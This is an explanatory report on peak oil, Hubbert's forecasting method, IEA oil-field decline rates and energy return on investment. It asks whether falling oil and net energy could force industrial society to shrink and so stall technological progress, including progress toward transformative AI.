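# Could Technological Progress Survive the Decline of Oil and a Setback to Civilisation?

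## What the question is and who disagrees about it

Oil supplies more of the world's energy than any other source and powers nearly all of its transport. The deposits are finite, and companies tend to drill the easiest ones first. Some writers conclude that industrial society will have to shrink within decades and that technological progress will end as it does. Others accept the same facts but expect other energy sources and less wasteful habits to replace oil. Since the late 2000s, this debate has overlapped with another about when artificial intelligence might transform the economy, because AI depends on industrial society's factories and power stations.

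### The terms

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins a lasting fall. The idea goes back to the American geologist M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that United States production would follow a bell-shaped curve and peak between 1965 and 1970 (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). Production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, but it rose past the old record when companies learned to extract oil from shale, so even the textbook example was not a lasting peak. Production can peak because depletion keeps producers from pumping more (a supply peak) or because buyers need less oil (a demand peak). A demand peak, which would happen if most drivers switched to electric cars, would mean that substitution was working. The decline rate is the percentage by which the output of a field, or of the world, falls each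 year. The International Energy Agency has warned that output from existing fields would fall by about 8% a year without steady investment, according to the German broadcaster DW. At that rate, a field that pumps 100,000 barrels a day this year would pump 92,000 next year.

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. If drilling, pumping and refining use one barrel's worth of energy for every twenty barrels delivered, the EROI is 20. The other nineteen barrels' worth is net energy, which is what remains for the rest of society. In Ecosophia's *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil*, John Michael Greer, who has written about peak oil since the 2000s, compares net energy to profit, since a business with enormous revenue can still go broke if its costs are larger. An energy descent is a fall, lasting decades, in the energy available to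 society. In principle, it could begin while the number of barrels produced was still rising.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery reorganises its night shift and so produces a tenth more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP rises by a tenth. Economists usually measure technological and organisational progress by TFP growth, but the measure is rough. TFP tends to fall in a slump because equipment stands idle, even though no knowledge has been lost. And because the calculation counts only labour and capital as inputs, cheaper fuel can raise TFP without any improvement in technology or organisation.

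In this report, a setback is a deep, lasting fall in output or trade that industry, states and knowledge survive, such as the Great Depression of the 1930s. A collapse is a large and persistent loss of the economic, technical and institutional capacities that industrial society needs. For example, a country that can't afford new transformers for its power grid has had a setback. It has collapsed if nobody there can make a transformer, buy one or train people to make them, and most other industries are in the same state.

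A persistent setback need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the phrase "irreversible civilizational collapse" for cases in which people can never restore the capacity for a viable future. They add that a recovery need not bring back today's technologies, so a society could recover in their sense, feeding and governing itself well, without ever making an advanced chip again.

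Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Systems that did most of the world's research and engineering would qualify. Much of the older debate is about "the singularity", a stronger idea than transformative AI, which could arrive without it. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI agents will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence many times over. He thinks it rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

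### Three questions that writers often run together

People disagree about whether the supply of energy will fall. Even those who are sure that oil will peak disagree about when. Economics from the Top Down (2026) holds that production will peak, but that the date depends on technological and social factors the early theorists failed to appreciate. A commentary in Fortune (February 2026) declared the age of scarcity over and described a lasting "Super Glut". Oil is also only one part of the energy supply, so the total might not fall if gas, nuclear and solar power grew while oil output declined.

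Whether energy supply will fall and whether that would slow technological progress are separate questions. Our Finite World's *Why oil prices don’t rise to consistently high levels* (2025) argues that every part of GDP requires some type of energy, so the economy is fundamentally a physical system. If so, a large enough fall in energy supply would reduce output unless people learned to get more from each unit of energy. Lower output may or may not slow invention, since a poorer society that makes fewer cars and takes fewer flights could still keep its laboratories open.

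The effect on AI is a separate question. AI needs compute, meaning the computing hardware and operations used to train and run it, and compute depends on electricity, chip factories and a great deal of borrowed money. A diesel shortage might hurt farmers badly but barely affect data centres. If the same shortage set off a banking crisis, however, that might halt data centre construction even with no loss of electricity. A slump would prevent transformative AI, rather than delay it, only if the lost capacities were never recovered.

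A pessimist about all of this needs a yes at every step. Plenty of people give one at the first step and stop there.

### How the debate developed

The disagreement predates the current AI boom. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity. In Resilience's *Deep thought* (2008), a reader who sent one of the report's articles to a peak-oil news site remarked that people who dismiss peak oil often cite rapid advances in technology, much as Ray Kurzweil does. Kurzweil, an inventor and computer scientist, is the best-known proponent of the singularity; *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress. In December 2008 Resource Insights' *The singularity* described the idea as a third revolution, after the agricultural and industrial ones, and called it a fantasy.

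Around 2010, the singularity and peak oil camps both drew heavily on engineers, took an interest in cognitive bias and stood outside the mainstream. Each extrapolated a curve from something real, computing power in one case and Hubbert's bell curve of oil production in the other, but they arrived at opposite futures. Part of the reason is probably that a chart of computing speed leaves out the cost of energy, while a chart of oil production leaves out what people might learn to do with less oil. Strictly, both could be right, because computing could improve fast enough to produce a singularity while energy grew steadily more expensive, as long as society did not collapse first.

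*Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (Resilience, 2010), by a computer scientist, ranks the four events in its title, with ">" meaning both "later" and "more serious". He found it almost inconceivable that oil production would peak later than about 2030. He also thought the peak was manageable, because people would only need to use oil a few percent more efficiently each year, as they had in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He thought a singularity of some kind was probably coming, though more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

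His most useful argument is that less oil does not obviously mean less automation. Greer and the novelist James Howard Kunstler expected scarce energy to bring back human labour in place of machines. The essay's counterexample is a security guard who drives to work in a pickup truck and perhaps flies to his daughter's wedding. A robot that replaced him would run on a little electricity, and the guard, out of work, would burn less oil than before. The example works for a robot that already exists, but it is little help in judging whether a shrinking economy would pay to develop one.

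Other critics attacked the singularity without relying on oil. In *Transhumanism*, the physicist Richard Jones announced a short book against what he calls the delusion of technological transcendence, with chapters on molecular nanotechnology and on uploading minds to computers. Part of his complaint is that transhumanists, who hope to remake human beings through technology, treat technology as destiny. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, replied that this is a straw man and that only one vocal strand of the movement thinks so. Jones's objection still bears indirectly on energy. If progress has no momentum of its own, it can stop for lack of money, fuel or political will, and past growth does not guarantee that it will continue. Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, argued on ecological grounds that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate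 how far technology depends on a healthy biosphere, and that we cannot count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue us.

The fullest attempt to connect energy decline with AI came in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) argues that fossil fuels will peak in the coming decades, and that renewables and nuclear power will not scale up in time because they depend on fossil fuels for their manufacture and on metals that grow harder to mine. A long recession would follow, because growth depends on energy. The series puts the probability of an energy descent in the next decades above 85%, and suggests that in some scenarios it could prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The series counts this as a possible benefit,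 because it would remove one way for humanity to destroy itself.

The 85% covers only the first of the three questions. A reader who accepted it, then gave even odds to a serious slowdown of progress and even odds to that slowdown stopping AI, would put the chance of all three at about 21%.

In the comments on the series, one critic pointed out that manufacturers can already make solar cells and batteries without particularly rare metals, and that electric trucks are on sale. The series' author partly conceded the point about trucks but maintained that replacing a whole transport system takes too long. By the end, they were arguing about cost and speed, and hardly about whether the change was possible. The author accepted something close to the critic's milder thesis, that energy becomes less affordable overall and GDP stays lower for a long period. This would be bad, but much less severe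 than the end of industrial civilisation.

A second disagreement, with Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, was not resolved. Denkenberger tends to think that once a substitute is on the market, the enormous incentive to sell it will make it spread. The author replies that energy prices cannot rise far enough to pay for the build-out, because recessions begin when energy costs reach about 10% of GDP. The author has the same worry about AI, writing in 2022 that AI uses little energy but that a breakdown in society's capacity to invest might stop it.

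In 2025 a newcomer to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, asked how likely it is that energy decline will seriously delay or end future AI development. The post noted that data centres need power to run and that building them takes oil for mining, shipping and processing the materials. It described three camps: people who expect an inevitable return to pre-industrial life, people who see no cause for worry, and people who expect some simplification while renewables and nuclear power grow. One reply objected that the word "inevitably" makes the first view easy to refute, while "may" makes the last one nearly impossible to deny.

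The longest replies argued that other energy sources could replace oil. Oil is mainly a transport fuel and seldom generates electricity, so coal and gas are the better comparison for data centres. Humanity uses less than 20 terawatts of primary energy, and the sun supplies some 170,000, though people can't tap all of it. The same commenter granted that a fully renewable grid would be unrealistically hard and expensive without a lot of hydroelectric or geothermal power.

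The newcomer also raised *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that modelled an end to economic growth, and a 2020 update that compared its scenarios with recent data. The answer was that neither work accounts for renewable resources replacing non-renewable ones, or for rising prices pushing buyers towards substitutes. None of the replies gave the probability the newcomer had asked for.

Two veterans of the peak-oil movement agree that output of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, peaked around 2005, but they now draw opposite conclusions from it. Greer sees the shale boom as a costly interlude in a long decline. The host of the C-Realm Podcast, in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony*, written in mid-2026, judges that the movement was "substantially right about conventional oil and catastrophically wrong about what would follow". In 2007 he had dismissed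 the singularity because Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the late 2020s, and industrial research, which has in fact lasted, seemed unlikely to continue for another twenty years.

### Four positions

Greer believes that decline will end industrial progress, but slowly and unevenly, over many generations. Resilience's *The long road down* gives 150 to 350 years as the usual time for a civilisation to fall. A decline that slow leaves decades for AI to arrive, so Greer's doubts about AI also depend on his belief, reported in *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism*, that language models cannot survive without subsidies that scarcity will cut off.

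Denkenberger and the LessWrong commenters with the longest replies think substitution keeps progress going, because as oil becomes scarce its price rises, and buyers and inventors turn to something else. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, goes further in an answer to Greer and denies that civilisation is outstripping its resources.

One view is that a setback would delay progress, but recovery would follow because knowledge and institutions would survive it. *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism* comes closest to this view. Its author expects useful invention, above all in biology, to continue with less energy, but doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence. The main worry about recovery, raised by a contributor to Edge, is that progress moved to another region when earlier civilisations failed, and a single global civilisation leaves no other region for it to move to.

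The podcast host now thinks AI will arrive before the decline matters, and expects machines to take over most of the thinking that decides what people research, build and finance. His forecast assumes that the world avoids a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war for the next dozen years or so.

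## Seventy years of peak-oil forecasts and the outlook for oil now

Most later peak-oil forecasts derive from the one Hubbert made in 1956, and they share its faults. He was then chief consultant for general geology at Shell's research company. The National Academy of Sciences had elected him the year before, partly for his work on hydrocarbon resources (Manga, 2023, *M. King Hubbert*). Calculating his bell-shaped curve takes little more than arithmetic.

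### How Hubbert made the forecast

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began with the growth of United States crude production, which rose by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930 and so doubled every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, so no finite deposit can sustain that growth for long. Fast growth also makes a resource look more durable than it is. Half the oil that American wells had produced by the end of 1955 had come up in the previous sixteen years.

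Any production curve must start at zero and return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total amount produced. An estimate of the recoverable total therefore sets the area under the whole curve, and past production has already fixed its left-hand side.

Hubbert estimated the total recoverable oil in the United States, including oil already produced, at 150 billion barrels. Each rectangle on his graph's grid represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the production curve had to equal six rectangles. Past production filled slightly more than two. Output was still rising, and the remaining area had to cover both the rest of the rise and a long decline, so the peak could hardly come later than about 1965. When he raised the total by 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight fields the size of East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

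The equation that people now attach to this method, and that Hubbert used in later work, is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

Here Q is all the oil produced up to year t, U is the recoverable total, k is the growth rate at the start, and T is the year of the peak. Q traces an S shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at U. Production in any one year, P, is the slope of the S:

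P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Early on, Q/U is close to zero and production grows at the rate k. As the oil runs down, the term in brackets shrinks and growth slows. If the total is 200 billion barrels, then when companies have produced 50 billion, P is k × 50 × 0.75, or 37.5k. At 100 billion it is k × 100 × 0.5, or 50k, and at 150 billion it is back to 37.5k. The product is largest at exactly half the total, so production peaks there.

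Applying the equation to Hubbert's own figures gives peak dates close to those he got by counting rectangles. Producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, including 2.42 billion in 1955. With a total of 150 billion, k is about 7.1% and the peak comes in late 1964. With 200 billion, k is about 6.3% and the peak comes in 1972.

The halfway rule comes from the symmetry of the logistic curve, but production in a real oil province need not rise and fall symmetrically. Hubbert knew this and required only that production pass through "one or several maxima" on its way back to zero. Production in Ohio, one of his examples, began its sharp rise in 1884, peaked around 1896 and was still declining slowly sixty years later.

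### Right about 1970, wrong about the world

American production peaked in 1970. Hubbert's forecast was impressive, although that date matched his more generous assumption and his main estimate was five years early.

For the world, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000 at about two and a half times mid-1950s output. Production did not peak then. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments, reports in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) that demand grew by an average of close to 1 million barrels a day (mb/d) each year between 2000 and 2024, and production reached nearly 98 mb/d.

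The forecast was wrong partly because nobody knew how much oil there was. A Standard Oil geologist had recently estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East. By 1956 the proved reserves there were larger than that, so Hubbert raised the figure to 375 billion and called it a rough order of magnitude.

Slower growth probably mattered as much. When little of the oil is gone, doubling the recoverable total delays a logistic peak by only about one doubling time of production. World production was growing by 7% a year when Hubbert wrote, so doubling the total would have delayed the peak by about ten years. This is why peak-oil writers have often dismissed large discoveries. Since 2000, growth has been close to 1% a year, and at 1% the same doubling delays the peak by about seventy years. Hubbert's method is therefore robust to errors about geology only while demand keeps growing fast.

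The production figures partly support Hubbert, who counted only crude oil, whereas the IEA's total includes many other liquids. According to the IEA, conventional crude made up 85% of world production in 2000 and just under 65% in 2024. That is about 64 mb/d in both years, so production of the kind of oil Hubbert counted has barely grown in a quarter of a century. Nearly all the increase came from natural gas liquids, shale oil, and heavy deposits such as the Canadian oil sands. The peak-oil writers who expected trouble with conventional crude were partly right, although a plateau of more than twenty years is very different from a bell curve.

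### Shale and the second American peak

Another of Hubbert's examples shows how a decline can reverse. Illinois had its first oil boom after 1905, when geologists could search only where bare rock showed through the glacial debris that covers most of the state. Production then fell for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with the seismograph, which let them map the rock under the debris, and by 1940 production had reached a second, considerably higher peak.

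Shale did the same for the whole country. Its oil, known as tight oil, sits in rock so dense that it hardly flows, so companies drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid. Tight oil helped the United States almost triple its production in fifteen years, to 20 mb/d in 2024, including liquids from natural gas. This raised U in the logistic equation. An analyst who fitted a curve to American production in 2005 could not have predicted the increase from it, because the data up to then showed no sign of it.

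Costs fell as well. The IEA estimates that a typical shale operator needed more than $90 a barrel to earn a reasonable return before the 2014 price crash. By 2024 it needed about $50, even though companies had already drilled some of the best land. Crews now drill horizontal wells three times as fast as they did in 2010.

Shale's weakness is that its wells decline quickly. A typical one produces around 80% of its lifetime output in its first two years, compared with less than 10% for a conventional well. Of the roughly 10,000 American tight-oil wells that started up in 2025, more than three-quarters only offset the decline of older wells. If companies had stopped completing new wells at the end of that year, output would have fallen by 35% within twelve months.

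### The peak-oil writers' reply

Greer bases his answer on that weakness. In Ecosophia's *A Sense of Déjà Vu*, written during the Biden presidency, he calls fracking "a temporary fix at best" and describes it as part of a repeating pattern. The shortages of the 1970s raised prices, the higher prices funded new fields in Alaska, the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea, and most people concluded that the problem was over. Those fields then ran down. The price spike of 2008 funded shale in the same way, and he expects shale to run down too. On his account, each round leaves most Americans poorer than before, so depletion brings a decline in steps rather than a sudden collapse.

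He admits that he and most other peak-oil writers got shale wrong. They thought it could not be profitable, and he still thinks so. He says they missed that "politics trumps economics". In his view, governments made sure that drillers could borrow almost without limit because the alternative was a crisis. This may be partly true of the early years of the boom, but it is harder to reconcile with the later fall in costs, since a business that breaks even at $50 a barrel doesn't need endless credit when oil sells for more than that.

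Greer also rejects the idea of a demand peak. He argues that prices would be falling if demand were close to peaking, and they were not. But producers can hold prices up by pumping less. According to the IEA, members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, had more than 5 mb/d of idle capacity in April 2025.

Greer's main argument is Jevons' paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that using coal more efficiently made it cheaper and so increased the amount people burned. Greer extends this to new sources of energy, arguing that wind and solar power reduce demand for fossil fuels, which keeps them cheap, so people burn more of them. History supports him, since the world burns more coal today than it did before it began using oil. But the argument weakens his case for an energy descent, because if new sources add to the old ones instead of replacing them, society ends up with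 more energy in total.

In an Ecosophia essay written after the 2024 election, Greer answers the shale figures by pointing to shale's lower net energy. He had once expected the next energy crisis around 2022. He now thinks one is possible before 2030 and is fairly certain of one before 2035. The war that curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 falls within that period, but we can infer little about depletion from it.

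### How fast oil fields decline

The IEA's 2025 study is the best evidence on the current effects of depletion. IEA analysts estimated two decline rates from the production records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields.

The observed decline rate is the average yearly fall in a field's output since its peak, even as the owners drill extra wells or pump in water to slow the fall. For conventional oil it is 5.6% a year, but it varies widely with field size and region. The largest fields decline by 2.7% a year and small ones by 11.6%. Fields in the Middle East decline by 1.8% a year and those in Europe, which are mostly offshore, by 9.7%.

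The natural decline rate is how fast output would fall if owners kept their fields running but invested nothing more. Few owners do this, so the IEA had to estimate the rate. It worked out how much extra oil companies get from their spending on existing fields and subtracted that from output. The result for conventional fields past their peak is about 8.5% a year.

The 8% a year in the IEA's warning is the natural decline rate for the whole world, shale included. At that rate, the world would lose about 5.5 mb/d every year, more than Brazil and Norway produce together, and production would fall to 42 mb/d by 2035. The same calculation for 2010 gives a loss of 3.9 mb/d a year. The annual loss has grown partly because the world now relies more on shale and deep-water fields and partly because it produces more oil.

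Companies have spent around $550 billion a year on oil and gas production since 2019, about 90% of it to replace lost output rather than add supply. The IEA calculates that $540 billion a year would keep production roughly level until 2050. Expected spending in 2025 was $570 billion.

If companies keep investing in existing fields, shale and projects they have already approved, but approve no new conventional projects, production falls to 82 mb/d in 2035 and 51 mb/d in 2050. Fields that have been discovered but not yet approved could add about 28 mb/d by 2050. The last 19 mb/d or so needed would have to come from undiscovered oil. That would require finding about 10 billion barrels a year, slightly more than the industry has managed recently.

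The cost of finding a barrel of conventional oil or gas rose by about half between 2015 and 2024, as depletion theorists would expect, but the cost of developing a conventional oil field has almost halved since 2017. It looks possible for production to stay level until mid-century, but this is not assured, because a new conventional project now takes almost twenty years to go from exploration licence to first oil.

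For the risk of collapse, the difference between a 3% and an 8% annual decline in output matters more than the date of the peak. Output falls slowly if investment continues, but a financial breakdown that stopped drilling everywhere would halve world output in a little over eight years, even with plenty of oil left in the ground. Shale output would fall first, but it could also recover first, because an American operator can get from approval to production in as little as three months.

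### A peak in demand or a peak in supply

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects oil demand under scenarios with different policy assumptions. The agency does not offer any of them as a forecast. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains the main ones. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect. A net-zero scenario works backwards from a limit of 1.5°C of warming.

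In the Stated Policies scenario, the world uses just over 101 mb/d of oil in 2035, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). In a new Additional Response Case, governments react to the Hormuz disruption by speeding up electrification and efficiency. Demand then falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050, and electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 mb/d.

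Oil demand does not peak before 2050 under Current Policies. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reported that the 2025 edition put demand at 105 mb/d in 2035 and 113 mb/d in 2050. OPEC expected 123 mb/d by mid-century. A figure of 106 mb/d for 2035 has also circulated since the 2026 edition. It matches neither Stated Policies nor the Additional Response Case, and is most likely the updated Current Policies figure, because Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little in a year.

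The range reflects politics more than geology. In the 2024 edition, demand peaked before 2030 in every scenario. A year later the IEA brought back its Current Policies scenario, which it had last used in 2019. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, attributes the scenario's return to pressure from the Trump administration.

A peak in oil supply and a peak in demand would look much the same on a graph of world production, but they would affect people differently. Suppose output falls from 100 to 85 mb/d. If the cause is depletion, buyers compete for the remaining oil and the price rises until some stop buying. Poor countries and businesses with thin margins drop out first, and everyone else has less to spend on other things. If output falls because drivers have bought electric cars, people travel as far as before and oil gets cheaper. The losers are oil companies and countries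 that depend on oil exports.

Price may not show whether oil output is falling because of short supply or weak demand. Short supply should raise the price and weak demand should lower it, but this test fails if recessions cap energy prices, as *The great energy descent* argues. A better test is what people get from their energy. If they travel less, heat their homes less and make fewer goods as oil output falls, short supply is the more likely cause, whatever the price is doing.

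A peak in supply can also lead to a peak in demand. In the Additional Response Case, a shortage pushes governments towards substitutes, which lowers demand. Demand would still be 85 mb/d in 2050, far more than the 51 mb/d that existing and approved projects could supply. New fields would be unnecessary only if demand fell much faster, as in the IEA's net-zero scenario, where it drops to about 55 mb/d by 2035. Carbon Brief's *IEA reiterates no new oil and gas needed* uses that scenario to draw a climate message from a study that the oil industry was expected to welcome as a case for spending.

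### What a 3% decline would do to total energy

A fall from 98 mb/d today to 51 mb/d in 2050 is a decline of roughly 3% a year. At exactly 3%, each year's output is 0.97 times the last, so output halves after n years, where 0.97^n = 0.5. This gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97, or about 23 years.

The effect of this on total energy depends on the other energy sources. Suppose oil supplies 30 of every 100 units of energy the world uses, which is close to its real share.

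| After 23 years | Oil | Other energy | Total | Growth needed in other energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the lost oil | 15 | 70 | 85 | none |
| Other sources make up the loss | 15 | 85 | 100 | 0.9% a year |
| Total energy grows by 1% a year | 15 | 110 | 125 | 2.0% a year |

If nothing replaced the lost oil, the world would lose 15% of its energy in 23 years, or about 0.7% a year. That would be a serious drag on the economy, and worse per person if the population grew, but it is much less than the halving of oil might suggest. Other sources would need to grow only slowly to keep total energy constant. They would need to grow about twice as fast for the total to rise by 1% a year, the rate to 2035 under Stated Policies in the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*.

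The table is too pessimistic about electric cars, which need roughly a third of the energy that petrol cars use over the same distance, so five units of electricity can do the work of fifteen units of petrol. But it also treats all energy as interchangeable, which makes it too optimistic. Airliners and most existing trucks and tractors cannot run on solar electricity, so a diesel shortage could do a great deal of harm even in a year when total energy was rising.

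Hubbert expected nuclear power to replace oil, and he devoted the last part of his 1956 paper to it. He calculated that a gram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as 13 barrels of oil. He also assumed that breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, would be standard in the comparatively near future. Seventy years later they are still rare, so this forecast was less accurate than his forecast of when American oil production would peak.

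## Whether falling net energy would force industrial society to shrink

The calculation for a 3% yearly decline in oil output did not subtract the energy used to produce the oil. Many peak-oil writers think this understates the danger, because future barrels will take more energy to produce than past ones did. The energy left for the rest of society should therefore fall faster than output.

### The argument from net energy

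Companies extract the richest and easiest deposits first, so the energy return on investment (EROI) of fossil fuels falls. The energy sector then needs a growing share of its own output to keep running, and it competes with everyone else for steel, engineers and loans. People put food, heating and repairs first, so the cuts fall on things a society can postpone, such as research, and on industries with long supply chains, such as chipmaking. Pessimists therefore expect technological progress to stop long before oil runs out. They add that renewables would not prevent this, because they return less energy than oil once did and because factories use fossil fuels to make them.

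The first part of the argument is easy to put in numbers. A sector that produces G units of energy spends G/EROI units to do so. That leaves G − G/EROI, and dividing by G gives the share of output that reaches the rest of society:

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Energy sector's share | Net share | Output needed for 100 net units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 111 |
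| 5 | 20% | 80% | 125 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 150 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 20 to 10 reduces society's net energy by about a twentieth, while a fall from 3 to 2 reduces it by a quarter. The curve of net energy against EROI has a slope of 1/EROI², which makes it a hundred times steeper at 2 than at 20. Peak-oil writers call the steep part the net-energy cliff, and they warn that a society could approach it for decades without noticing much. EROI has little effect on net energy once it is much above 8, according to David Murphy in *The Energy Return on Investment threshold*.

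Some forecasts show oil's net energy falling steeply soon. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy, Longaretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates that producing liquid fuels takes about 15% of the energy in them, and projects that this share will reach half by 2050, which would reduce EROI from between 6 and 7 to 2. The 2022 series on the Effective Altruism Forum emphasizes this projection.

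Oil's falling EROI would affect the total energy supply less than one might expect. Suppose again that oil provides 30 of every 100 units of energy and that its output halves in 23 years. Production now uses 15% of oil's energy, so those 30 units leave 25.5 for society. The remaining 15 units, at an EROI of 2, would leave 7.5. Society would lose 18 units, compared with 15 if we ignore the energy used in production. To replace the lost energy, other sources would have to grow by 1.0% a year instead of 0.9%. Net energy would fall badly across the whole economy only if the other sources, or whatever replaces oil, also had a very low EROI.

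### How much surplus a civilisation needs

Hall, Balogh and Murphy (2009), in *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?*, put the minimum EROI for oil at about 3, measured at the well. From the energy in the crude, they subtracted the energy needed to refine and deliver it and to build and maintain the trucks and roads that make the fuel useful. They found that about three units of energy had to leave the well for every unit used to drive a vehicle.

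This is the minimum for keeping trucks on the road. They had also hoped to work out how much more a society needs for medicine, education and the arts, but admitted that they had not managed to.

Hall and other colleagues later estimated the EROI needed for different activities in a diagram called the "Pyramid of Energetic Needs". It rises from extracting fuel, through growing food at an EROI of 5, to health care at 12 and the arts at 14. Peak-oil sites often treat these values as thresholds below which a society loses first its arts and then its hospitals. But the original caption, which Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?* reproduces, limits the values to conventional oil at the well-head and calls some of them "increasingly speculative".

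The ordering is doubtful too. Medieval Europe founded universities while relying on firewood, oats and wind for energy, so a society can have some education with a tiny energy surplus. A chip industry would be harder to support, because it needs a vast market to pay for its factories.

Lambert, Hall and colleagues compared countries in *Energy, EROI and quality of life*. Literacy, access to clean water and other measures of welfare rose with energy use and with EROI, up to about 150 gigajoules a person a year or an EROI of 20. Above those levels, countries with more energy did no better. These correlations can't show what would happen to a rich country whose energy supply shrank, because wealth pays for both schools and power stations. If anything, the levelling-off counts against the pessimists, because the average American uses nearly twice 150 gigajoules. The United States could therefore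 lose a lot of energy before it reached the range where welfare and energy rise together.

### Tainter on complexity, Greer on repairs

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known account of why a society might fail to adapt. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, specialists and infrastructure. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Once profitable conquests ended, the empire had to support its army and administration from the yearly harvest, and emperors debased the coinage to cover the shortfall. Eventually a society has so little in reserve that a shock it could once have absorbed breaks it up. Cheap energy delays that point, so falling net energy would bring it closer.

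Tainter thinks research suffers from the same diminishing returns. Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, found that patents per inventor in the United States fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that continuing to double the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each advance takes more people than the last, progress slows even if research budgets hold steady.

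Tainter's theory is probably the best reason to connect net energy with technological progress, but it doesn't predict how much research a poorer society would pay for. A fall in EROI from 10 to 5 would leave society with 80 of every 100 units of energy produced, instead of 90. The world spends only about 2% of its output on research and development, so a loss of that size could be several times the whole research budget. Governments and companies could cut research, or they could protect it and cut something else.

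In *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), Greer models how a society maintains its capital, which includes everything it has built or trained, from bridges to skilled workers. Suppose a society has 100 units of capital, loses 5% of it each year, and can produce only 4 units of repairs and replacements a year. Its capital shrinks, and the annual loss shrinks with it, until the society is poorer but stable at 80 units, where repairs and replacements equal the loss.

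If the society also depends on a resource that is running out, however, the amount available for repairs keeps falling, perhaps from 4 units to 3.9 and then 3.8. The balance point falls with it, so the society never reaches it. Greer calls this catabolic collapse, after the way a starving body consumes its own tissue. It happens in stages because abandoning some of the capital brings temporary relief.

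Greer's model is sound as far as it goes, and its first half fits cities that fall behind on maintaining their water mains. But the downward spiral requires the resource to keep running out. Sunlight does not run out, although solar panels wear out after 25 to 30 years. If a panel yields enough energy to replace itself many times over, a society that runs on panels has Greer's milder problem of upkeep. Both Greer's model and the argument from net energy therefore depend on the EROI of the replacement energy sources.

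### At the well and at the point of use

For years, the usual comparison favoured fossil fuels over their replacements, with published energy returns typically above 25 for fossil fuels and about 10 for solar power. Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019) pointed out in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* that these figures describe different stages. The fossil figure is measured at the well or mine, before oil is refined or coal is burned to make electricity, while the solar figure is for electricity that is ready to use. They also found that fossil fuels return about 30 at the well or mine, but only about 6 where petrol, gas or electricity reaches the customer.

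Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, reviewed the published estimates and adjusted them all to measure energy at the point of use. Solar, wind and hydropower had an EROI of 10 or more, while oil was well below 10. This correction came from within the field, as lead author David Murphy had helped to calculate the minimum EROI in 2009.

The pyramid's requirement of 14 for the arts is for crude oil at the well, and a lot of that energy is gone by the time the fuel reaches a customer. Solar's return of about 11 therefore doesn't imply that a solar-powered society would have no theatres, though the pyramid is commonly misused in this way.

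Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, extended the comparison to useful energy, meaning the heat, light and motion that people get. A petrol engine wastes most of its fuel as heat, whereas an electric motor wastes very little. The energy return on investment (EROI) of fossil fuels in 2020 was about 8.5 at the point of use but only about 3.5 in useful energy. Renewable electricity needed an EROI of 4.6 to supply as much net useful energy as fossil fuels.

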